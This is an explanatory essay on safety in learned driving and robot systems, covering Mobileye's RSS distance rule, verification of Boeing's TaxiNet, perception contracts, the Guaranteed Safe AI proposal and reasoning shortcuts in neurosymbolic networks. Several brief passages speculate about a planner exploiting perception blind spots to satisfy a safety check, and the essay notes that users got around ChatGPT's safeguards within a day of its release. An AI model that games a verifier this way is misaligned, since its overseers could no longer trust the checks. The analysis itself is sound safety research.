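When Waymo has no better fix ready, it restricts where its cars may go. After the flood incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. In November, it took them off freeways altogether.

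These restrictions are the clearest example of hand-written decisions in Waymo's system in 2026. People decide which roads the cars may not use, and no amount of training data changes that. The restrictions also work when perception fails, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot misread a freeway closure, however poorly it recognizes cones. They make the cars less useful, and Waymo treats them as temporary.

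Waymo still combines learned and hand-written parts, but learning now extends beyond perception. People set the limits on where and when the cars operate, and they can change which concerns take priority. Waymo says a learned model now proposes the path within those limits. Tesla describes using even less hand-written code to choose the path. Neither arrangement prevents training from influencing what the car tries to do.

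### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less than people do. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June than comparable human drivers would have had.

The figure compares the whole service with human drivers, so the result can't be credited to the written part of the system alone. The service also includes sensors that cover every direction, learned perception and planning, detailed maps, remote staff, and limits on where the cars go. The software also never gets drunk or looks at a phone. To measure what the written checks contribute, Waymo would have to compare the same cars on the same roads with and without those checks, at least in simulation. The 270 million miles also combine many software releases, and the share of driving that was learned may have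 differed between them.

Crash statistics also leave out most of the failures in the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect or the November closed-lane incidents. A car can have the wrong priorities around school buses for months without adding to its crash count if no child steps into its path.

### Mobileye's following distance

Mobileye has kept a hand-written safety layer and published its mathematics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced it as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. RSS defines when a situation is dangerous and how the car must respond. A planner, learned or hand-written, can propose any manoeuvre, and RSS rules out those that would break its limits. Mobileye still presents RSS as a fixed, explicit part of its self-driving system, alongside networks that handle perception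 and many other tasks.

RSS promises less than complete safety. A car that obeys it should never *cause* a crash, but someone else can still hit it. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The terms are:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance, and v_f is the speed of the car in front.
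- ρ is the rear car's response time, in seconds.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car promises to apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front.

The formula assumes the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only as hard as the rule requires. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

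Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². These values are only for illustration. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. Braking takes another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore

10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

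People still have to choose the numbers. If the rear car is required to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum gap drops to 22 metres. Other drivers are more likely to cut into a long gap, while a short one relies on good tyres and a dry road. But the choice is open to inspection, and a regulator can dispute the value of b with Mobileye in a way that nobody can dispute the value of a weight in a neural network.

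The calculation also takes the speeds and the presence of the front car as given. Suppose the perception module reports that the front car is doing 20 m/s when it is doing 15. At 15 m/s the front car would stop in 14.1 metres, so the required distance is 51.3 metres. The rear car stays only 40.4 metres behind, which is nearly 11 metres too close, although its software calculates that it is following the rule.

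If the perception module misses a stationary car ahead, the software never calculates the 65.4-metre gap that the formula requires, because it has no front car to put into the formula. If the module doesn't detect the car until it is 30 metres away, the rear car can no longer stop in time.

| What perception gets wrong | Actual distance | Distance required | Speed at impact, braking at 4 m/s² | Speed at impact, braking at 8 m/s² |
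|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 m | 40.4 m | Just avoids impact | Stops well short |
| Front car's speed, by 5 m/s | 40.4 m | 51.3 m | 21 mph | Stops 17 m short |
| Stationary car, until 30 m away | 30 m | 65.4 m | 38 mph | 25 mph |

The last column shows how much the cautious assumptions help. A car that can brake harder than assumed avoids a crash when speed is misjudged, even though the guarantee no longer applies. The assumptions don't help when the system fails to detect a car, because the rule then leaves no margin for it.

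These errors are passive, but a planner trained with a penalty for breaking RSS could learn to exploit them by moving the car into positions from which the perception module underestimates the danger.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors recognised that RSS depends on perception. They distinguish dangerous misses from "ghosts", false positives that make the car respond to something that isn't there. They propose building separate perception systems from different sensors, so that one can detect what another misses. If a camera system and a radar-and-lidar system each missed a dangerous object in one hour out of 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But heavy rain can impair both at once, and the more often their errors coincide, the closer the combined rate comes to one in 10,000.

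## A starfish-injecting robot and a taxiing aircraft

Mobileye's distance rule fails when an input is wrong, but the rule doesn't show how often that happens. The chance that a misperception leads to a wrong action can be calculated for two simpler machines, an underwater robot that injects starfish and an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway.

### Injecting starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish have caused about 40% of the coral loss on the Great Barrier Reef over 30 years, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. Matthew Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built COTSbot, a robot that kills the starfish with a single injection of bile.

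The robot follows a short injection rule. It travels 1.1 metres above the coral, the best height for its camera. When its detector reports a starfish, it drops to 0.9 metres, the full reach of its injector, fires, and climbs back up, which takes about five seconds. The camera loses focus at the lower height, so the robot relies on what it detected before it dropped.

An early detector looked for spiky textures and was only about 65% accurate, partly because some corals are spiky too. Dayoub then trained a new detector on photographs, many of them from cameras worn by divers. In the laboratory, it rejected the 3D-printed starfish that the team had put on the floor, so the team replaced them with stickers made from the divers' photographs. The detector accepted these, and the robot sometimes drove its needle through the vinyl into the floor. Training had led the detector to count a flat picture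 of a starfish as a starfish, but not a solid model.

ASME puts the robot's accuracy at 99%, and QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* gives 99.4% for detection. Neither figure separates missed starfish from false positives.

The New Daily (2015) reported that an operator would confirm each starfish before the robot could inject it. According to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*, researchers confirmed them over many trials through a Wi-Fi link to a boat, then let the robot inject on its own while they monitored it. Dayoub explained in Vision Systems Design's *Vision-guided underwater robot to seek and destroy harmful starfish* that when an identification is uncertain, the robot takes a photograph for a person to check later. The robot's successor, RangerBot, also detects and injects starfish, and navigates by camera alone.

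### What 99% means when starfish are rare

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements from COTSbot. Suppose a robot photographs a hectare of reef in 10,000 pictures, each covering one square metre and containing at most one starfish. Its detector is right 99% of the time, both when there is a starfish and when there isn't. The robot injects whatever the detector reports as a starfish.

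| Starfish per hectare | Starfish injected | Other things injected | Injections that hit a starfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 15 | 15 | 100 | 13% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |

ASME describes one starfish per hectare as harmless and 15 as unsustainable. At 15 per hectare, COTSbot would find nearly all of them, but about seven out of eight injections would go into something else. It carries enough bile for 200 injections, so it would run out in less than two hectares, after killing about 26 starfish. For nine out of ten injections to hit a starfish, the detector would have to raise a false alarm in no more than about one of every 6,000 pictures without a starfish.

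The real robot may do much better. It can photograph the same object several times before injecting it, and "99% accuracy" might mean that 99% of its injections hit starfish. But the figure alone doesn't show whether the robot does better, and neither would a trial in the middle of an outbreak, when even the detector in the example would look good. As the robot kills starfish and they become rarer, a growing share of its injections hit something else, even if the detector doesn't change.

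A human check helps most here. At 15 starfish per hectare, a person would have to look at about 115 reports instead of 10,000 pictures. If that person is also right 99% of the time and makes different mistakes from the detector, about 94% of the approved injections will hit a starfish. The benefit shrinks if both mistake the same spiky corals for starfish. *A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later detector that helps marine experts identify starfish during surveys and doesn't inject anything.

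The wrong injections, like the Inverness camera's mistakes, would be passive errors under a correct written rule.

### Steering an aircraft by camera

A wrong injection has little or no effect on what the starfish robot photographs next. A taxiing aircraft is different because each steering error moves the camera. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a neural network that uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

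Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how often this arrangement fails. They divided the aircraft's position into five zones (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and its heading into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures for which the true answer was known and counted its readings. The result is a *confusion matrix*. This is the one for heading:

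| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each number by the total for its row gives a probability. For example, when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet reads the heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675.

These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a *Markov model*, in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present one. At each step, the model draws a reading at random from the matrix rows that match the aircraft's true position and heading. The controller then chooses to steer left, right or straight, and the aircraft moves to its new state. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, heading straight, has a 27% chance of turning right in the first step and a 12% chance of turning left,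 although it should do neither. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all possible sequences of steps.

The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centreline, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees from the centreline's direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the probability of failure as curves. The failure rates below come from working through their printed model code for 30 steps. The second column is for the system with a *run-time guard*, a check that can reject a picture before the controller uses it.

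| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position read correctly | 62% | 66% |
| Heading read correctly | 70% | 76% |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 21% | 14% |
| Aircraft turns too far | 25% | 13% |

The researchers built the guard by running 5,554 other pictures through the network and looking for patterns of activity that accompanied large errors. When such a pattern appears, the system discards the picture and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of pictures pass. The guard improves accuracy modestly, but because errors accumulate in a closed loop, it reduces departures from the taxiway by a third and excessive turns by almost half.

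These percentages describe the model and not Boeing's aircraft. The model is so coarse that a single wrong turn can move the aircraft into the next zone. It also treats each retaken picture as independent of the last, which puts the chance of aborting within 30 steps at about one in a million. In fog, though, the second picture would probably be as bad as the first.

In the printed code, the modelled aircraft never fails if every reading is correct, whichever zone it starts in, so every failure comes from perception rather than the written controller. About 99% of the departures from the taxiway are on the right-hand side, because TaxiNet often misreads a straight heading as left but rarely as right, and the controller steers right whenever it receives a "left" reading near the centreline. An observer in the control tower might suspect that the aircraft had been told to leave the taxiway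 on that side.

### The same network in the dark

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the aircraft will encounter the same mix of pictures as their test set. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides that set into bright and dark pictures. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures and 54% of the dark ones. In the dark pictures where the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight, the network classified it as pointing left 621 times and straight 499 times.

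They then calculated the worst-case chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting straight on the centreline. It was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. With the pictures pooled, as in the earlier analysis, it was 31%. The controller is the same in both conditions, so a regulator who relied on the pooled figure would overestimate the risk in bright light about tenfold and greatly underestimate it in the dark.

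Splitting the data works for conditions that someone has thought to list. Covering an unlisted condition, such as snow on the taxiway, would first require pictures of it. Watson and colleagues also prove rules that bound the chance of failure when the listed conditions follow one another in any order.

### Contracts for perception

Engineers can also set limits on how wrong perception may be, instead of measuring how often it errs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe such a limit, called a *perception contract*. For every true state x of the machine, the contract M(x) is the set of readings that the perception module may give. R is a set of safe states that the machine should never leave. The contract has to meet two conditions:

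- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and every environment e in an agreed range, the module's reading h(x, e) belongs to M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every state x in R and every reading in M(x), the controller's response takes the machine to another state in R.

If both hold, a machine that starts in R stays there, because every step ends in a state from which the next step is also safe. For Mobileye's rule, a contract could limit the error in the estimate of the front car's speed.

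Software can prove correctness, which depends on the controller and how the machine moves. Conformance depends on the network and the outside world, so engineers test it on sample data. A natural contract for TaxiNet would forbid the network from mistaking a position left of the centreline for one right of it, or the reverse. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that the network makes no such blatant errors, but their counts include eight among nearly 6,000 pictures taken slightly to one side of the line. Eight errors barely change the result in the Markov model, but even one breaks the contract, so the proof no longer applies.

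Mitra's group and others have used contracts to verify lane keeping and automated landing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers the landing work. But a machine's true state is unknown while it is running, so it can't look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore work backwards from the reading to the set of states that could have produced it. If any of those states is dangerous, the controller acts as if the riskiest one were true. They tested this correction in simulations of automatic cruise control, including some in rain and fog. It kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios where misperception had made it unsafe, and made the corrected trips only 2.8% longer on average.

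They attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance, in which the set of possible states left out the true state. A second neural network produced that set, so the written rule, though now more cautious, still depended on a learned component.

Two other approaches move that dependence without removing it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera and network with a learned surrogate and calculates every state the aircraft could reach under any reading the surrogate can produce. The proof is sound for the surrogate, which still has to resemble the real camera. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a Markov model with ranges of probabilities instead of single values, then tests whether the model fits the place where the machine will operate. This seems more promising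 to me, since the test might reveal a wrong assumption about the new place.

### From taxiways to powerful AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar three-part plan for AI systems far more capable than one that taxis an aircraft. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the taxiway analysis, these parts are the 8-metre limit, the Markov model and the model checker.

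Under this plan, the AI system can be a black box with learned decisions. People write limits on its behaviour, not its goals. This demands less than writing every decision, and it suits systems whose decisions nobody could write.

A proof of this kind has a large advantage over testing because it covers every situation in the world model, including those no tester would have tried. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. But a proof doesn't cover anything the world model leaves out or gets wrong. It also can't establish that a term such as "harm" in the specification matches what people mean by it.

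The proposal acknowledges this second gap. It ranks specifications from 0 (none) to 7 (everything people might want in every context). At level 4, people write the specification in logic, but neural networks link some of its concepts to physical states. This divides the work as in the weeding robot, but adds a proof. If a network determines which states count as "a person is harmed", a proof that nobody will be harmed shows only that the network will not classify any resulting state as harm.

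Replacing such networks with written definitions is hard because people can recognise things without being able to write down how they do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program a rocket-steering algorithm, but not the image processing by which they recognise their own mother. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these definitions by specifying safety for the whole system. For example, a rule for a car can forbid collisions without defining what every pedestrian looks like. Such a rule is easier to write, but the car still needs perception to obey it.

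### How its authors answer the objection

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They begin with uncertainty, which the model can include. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and the proof covers n steps, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, the guarantee is 96% for an hour and 42% for a day. The formula shows how quickly assurance fades, but someone has to supply ε. TaxiNet's error rates came from 11,108 pictures and were badly wrong for a dark evening. An average error rate is also not a safe value for ε when a planner can seek out the model's mistakes.

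The proposal partly anticipates this. It warns that a stand-in for harm may track it well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the stand-in. It also requires that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, which removes the incentive to keep raising a score. That would help with a weeding robot that sought out glare to lower its weed count. It helps less when the system has some other aim and only needs its plan to pass the check, because the plan could pass by exploiting a blind spot.

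Their second reply is that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. I find this the least convincing of the three. People might be unable to audit such an AI's model even if it were accurate, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them, which is sound but could rule out many useful actions. Good predictions also don't guarantee good decisions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation or later updates.

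The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is right, and it matters in practice, because an engineer who has to write "the lighting is the same as in the test pictures" may stop and ask about dusk. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues add monitors that check the model's assumptions while the car is moving and switch to a backup if an assumption fails. But a monitor also perceives the world through sensors, so it needs a way to detect trouble without sharing the main system's blind spots.

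### Where the programme stands

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based on these ideas. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

Both parts have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so funding a team to train specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann now directs the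 programme, which is due to end in late 2027, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

The new tools should let large groups of AI agents produce proofs quickly. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. AI can help write specifications too, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations from ordinary language into logic are usually well formed but often change the original meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated specification gives false assurance.

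The programme is starting with cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. ARIA chose cybersecurity because it is urgent and gives faster feedback, but the choice also avoids most of the grounding problem. A firewall receives data in formats that people defined, so it can recognise a packet without a trained perception network. Ammann's list of possible later applications includes medical devices, aircraft and robots working around people, and many of those will need such a network.

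## Traffic rules applied to concepts a network taught itself

The weeding robot's detector learned from photographs in which people had marked every plant. Labels like these take a lot of work. BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam pictures for research on self-driving cars, describes each scene with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a traffic light is red. Labeling the correct actions takes only four answers per scene: whether to move forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

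Many *neurosymbolic* systems, which join a neural network to explicit logic, therefore skip the concept labels. People write the rules that lead from concepts to actions and supply the correct actions for each picture, and the network has to learn the concepts from these. The rules stay fixed and the system can be built to always obey them, but nothing guarantees that the network's "red light" concept will correspond to actual red lights. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study what they call *reasoning shortcuts*, where the network gets the right answers through concepts with the wrong meaning.

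### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. The network outputs a probability p for a pedestrian and r for a red light. If it treats the two as independent, the rule turns them into

probability of stopping = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

A training picture shows a pedestrian and no red light, so the correct action is to stop. A network that outputs p = 0.9 for a pedestrian and r = 0.2 for a red light stops with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. A network that outputs p = 0.2 and r = 0.9 has mistaken the pedestrian for a red light, but it also stops with probability 0.92. The training loss depends only on how the action compares with the correct one, so it is the same for both networks.

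With two concepts, there are four true situations and four possible reports. If the network gives the same report for all pictures of the same situation, it amounts to a map from situations to reports, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such maps. The third column of the table lists the reports that lead to the correct action on an ordinary trip.

| True situation | Ordinary action | Reports that produce it | Emergency action | Reports that are right for both |
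|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Go | Red light |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Stop | Pedestrian, or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Stop | Pedestrian, or both |

Only one report gives the correct stop/go answer for an empty road with no red light, while three reports do for each of the other three situations. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps give perfect stop/go answers, and one of them is the intended map. More pictures of the same four situations would not help, because all 27 maps already answer all four correctly.

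In 2023, Marconato and colleagues imagined reusing the learned concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The last column shows which reports work on both ordinary and emergency trips. A lone red light must now be reported as only a red light, and whenever a pedestrian is present, the report must include "pedestrian". This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 maps.

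Of the 23 maps that fail, eight only make the ambulance wait at red lights it could have passed. The other 15 make it drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation.

The four surviving maps all report pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present. If people label the red lights in pictures that contain pedestrians, only the intended map is left.

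An ambulance with one of the 15 dangerous maps might brake for every pedestrian on ordinary trips but drive at pedestrians in emergencies. This comes very close to goal misgeneralization, since the feedback in training was correct and the vehicle keeps its skills. Unlike the weeding robot's detector, this network learned from the correct actions, and training shaped its concepts to fit those actions.

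The written rule is still correct, and correcting the concepts would fix the ambulance without changing the rule. But reading the rule would not reveal the problem. People could find and delete a misused concept in Pong because its name was accurate, whereas the name in the ambulance is misleading. If the ambulance stopped for a pedestrian, the system's explanation would list a red light as the reason. A formal proof that it always stops for pedestrians would be misleading in the same way.

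In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of this research, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate actions that follow the rules in the conditions the system was trained for. An ordinary car can label pedestrians wrongly and still stop for them. Shortcuts become a problem when someone changes the rules, reuses the concepts or relies on the system's explanation.

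### When the rules pin down the concepts

The count works for any set of rules. Write g for a true combination of concepts, α for the network's map from true to reported combinations, and β for the rule that turns a combination into an action. A map fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps that meet this condition, minus one for the intended map. If M combinations require the same action and all of them occur in training, a network can map each one to any of the M, which multiplies the count by M^M. In the traffic example, "go" contributes a factor of 1¹ and "stop" a factor of 3³. A network can also mix several of these maps, so two shortcuts can produce infinitely many more.

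The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives conditions under which a count of zero is enough. Any network that fits the correct actions perfectly has then learned the intended concepts, provided that:

- the concepts capture everything in the picture that matters for the action;
- each picture shows one definite combination of concepts;
- each combination leads to one definite action;
- hedging doesn't pay, meaning that a network which splits its probability between combinations with different actions ends up less sure of any action than if it had committed to one.

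The theorem also assumes unlimited training data. Some of its assumptions are hard to meet in street scenes. For example, a picture taken in fog may not show for certain whether anyone is on the road, which violates the second condition.

A count of zero is hard to reach, too. If the network can learn any map, the count can be zero only if each action corresponds to a single combination of concepts. That is impossible with two actions, stop and go, and four combinations, however many pictures there are.

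The count depends on the rules, the situations that occur in training, the training objective, and the range of maps the network can learn. A small example from the overview shows how much each matters. A network sees pictures of handwritten digits and has to learn what they are from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It reads each digit separately and can call it anything from 0 to 9. There are ten ways to make 9 and six ways to make 5, so 60 maps fit both sums.

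| Change to the task | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Rules: the network must also get the products right, 20 and 6 | 4 |
| Objective: the network must be able to redraw each digit from its report | 36 |
| Data: two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| Network: the same four sums, but it reads each pair as a whole | 4,860 |

Adding the products leaves four maps, not one as the overview states, because swapping the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. The two extra sums leave only the intended map, since the 5 has to be half of ten and the other three digits follow from it. But this works only because the network must map a 5 to the same value wherever it appears. If a network processes both digits together, it can map each pair differently, and the extra sums rule out almost nothing.

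### What happened in experiments

The count shows which shortcuts are possible, but a network might still learn the intended concepts by luck. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether this happens, using three methods of combining networks with rules. In one task, the network had to say whether the number of ones among three bits was odd or even. It received the true bits as input and only had to pass them on to the rules, but it was trained on the final answer alone. The researchers kept training until they had 30 networks per method with nearly perfect answers, and all of them had learned a shortcut.

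The team also trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of the networks that answered almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the figure dropped to zero in both tasks.

Separate processing was no longer enough when the training data had gaps. In a third task, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers scored answers and concepts with F1, which is 100 when there are no false positives or misses and falls as either increases. The answers scored between 85 and 99, but the concepts scored less than 1, so the networks usually got the sum right while misreading nearly every digit.

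A second task helped much more. On a small set of digit pairs, networks that learned only addition scored about 0 on concepts, and networks that learned only multiplication scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both scored at least 98.

BDD-OIA is a harder test because its pictures show real streets. The team used a method that guarantees that its output obeys the written rules, for example that a car told to stop must not also move forward. The table compares this method with variants that use concept labels and with an earlier system that learned its decision layer.

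| How the system was trained | Action score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only, with the written rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept labels, with a learned decision layer | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The system that learned from actions alone chose better actions than the other two systems with written rules, although its concepts were far worse. In the traffic example, a shortcut gave no advantage in training over the intended concepts. In BDD-OIA it may have given one, since distorting the concepts seems to have raised the action scores by a few points. The misperception would then be an error that training itself exploited. But some of BDD-OIA's concept labels are wrong, which may also have lowered the scores of the systems that learned from them.

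The strict two-part design, in the third row, had the lowest action score of the four. The system with the learned decision layer did better on both measures, though it also used extra concepts that nobody had named.

Sometimes the rules themselves supply the training signal, and a network can satisfy them without learning anything. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a network that gets no labels for the digit 6, only a rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can obey this rule by never calling an upside-down picture a 9. In a simpler case from Marra and colleagues, the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third, and a network can meet it by calling every picture 0.

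### Symmetry, and why checking is hard

Pedestrians and red lights are easy to confuse because the stop rule treats them identically, so swapping them leaves the rule unchanged. Swapping each pair of concepts and seeing whether the rules stay the same is a simple check for this problem. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that a set of rules can be free of shortcuts only if every such swap changes the rules, but that this condition isn't enough. The paper considers maps that use every concept exactly once.

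A network can satisfy a rule while giving its concepts the wrong names. Suppose the only rule for a traffic light is that green is followed by yellow, yellow by red, and red by green. Swapping the names of any two colours breaks the order, but a network can call green "yellow", yellow "red" and red "green" without breaking it. The paper's example has the same structure, with numbers that count round in a circle. Labelling one colour correctly is enough to fix the names, because the order then determines the other two.

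Another of their examples needs two labels. A network has to identify pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, given only that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Eight ways of matching the four digits to the pictures satisfy both sums. Labelling the picture of the 0 leaves two, and then labelling the picture of the 1 leaves one.

For larger rule sets, Takemura and colleagues provide one program that searches for wrong maps and another that adds labels until no wrong maps remain. A single wrong map proves that a rule set admits shortcuts, and checking it is quick. Proving that no wrong map exists is much harder. They show that this problem is *coNP-complete*, which means that a fast method for every rule set would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Counting the shortcuts is at least as hard, and so is finding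 the smallest repair in general. Engineers can still check many practical rule sets, but they can't be sure of getting an answer for a large one.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found a problem with applying this theory of symmetry to real benchmarks. The theory assumes that every concept takes its values from the same list, as digits do, but in a benchmark with coloured objects, colour and size have different lists. When the lists were padded to equal length, symmetry appeared not to explain 91% of the pairs of alternative solutions. When Xu let each concept have its own relabelling, the figure was 0%.

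Xu proves that, for yes-or-no concepts, such relabellings account for all the alternatives exactly when the whole set of combinations can be described by conditions about odd and even numbers, such as "an even number of these concepts are true". The size of such a set is always a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). In the traffic example, three combinations mean "stop", so relabelling values can't account for all the alternatives.

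Xu also looked for shortcuts in trained networks. Across 40,000 tests of digit arithmetic, 94 answers were right despite misread digits of the kind the theory describes, and all 94 were multiplications whose correct answer was zero. Anything times zero is zero, so a network that recognizes one zero can misread the other digit and still get the right answer. When Xu changed the arithmetic so that 7 played the role of zero, the shortcuts appeared at 7 instead. Ordinary, unrelated misreadings would have produced about two thirds as many, so training added some of the shortcuts but not most. The theory also allowed shortcuts at twelve other answers, but none appeared there.

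### Comparing the remedies

The second column shows how many of the 27 maps in the traffic example would remain after each remedy, which gives a rough measure of what the remedy achieves.

| Remedy | Maps left | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label both concepts in every situation | 1 | People must label many pictures | Rare combinations may have no labels |
| Train on the emergency task as well | 4 | Correct actions for a second task | A suitable task may be hard to find |
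| Make the network redraw the scene | 6 | A second network and more computing | Street scenes are hard to redraw |
| Process each concept separately | 1 | A way to isolate each object | Isolating a pedestrian already takes a detector |
| Train several networks that disagree | 27 | Five to ten networks | It exposes shortcuts without removing them |

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but the labels have to cover the right combinations. If people label only pictures that show a pedestrian or a red light alone, the network can still report a pedestrian, a red light or both when both are present, so three maps remain possible. According to Xu, BDD-OIA has 20 concepts that can vary independently, which makes more than a million combinations. People can instead label just a few typical examples of each concept and have the network compare new pictures with them. The overview by Marconato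 and colleagues reports that this can work as well as full labelling if pictures of each concept form clearly separate groups. But it lists neither method as having removed every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

A second task helps because its correct answers can also serve as concept labels. In an emergency, the correct action is to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, so the correct action for each emergency picture shows whether it contains one. Labelling pedestrians directly would leave the same four maps as this second task does. A second task that also treated pedestrians and red lights alike would add no information.

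Redrawing the scene forces the network to report different situations differently. This rules out calling everything a red light, but not swapping pedestrians with red lights, because a swap loses no information. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both redrawing and concept labels, but the two remedies can complement each other. In the task with 16 digit pairs, neither redrawing nor a partial set of concept labels was enough alone for any of the three methods. Using both, along with a term that encouraged the networks to use the full range of digits, raised the concept score to 96 or more for two of the methods, but only to 47 for the third.

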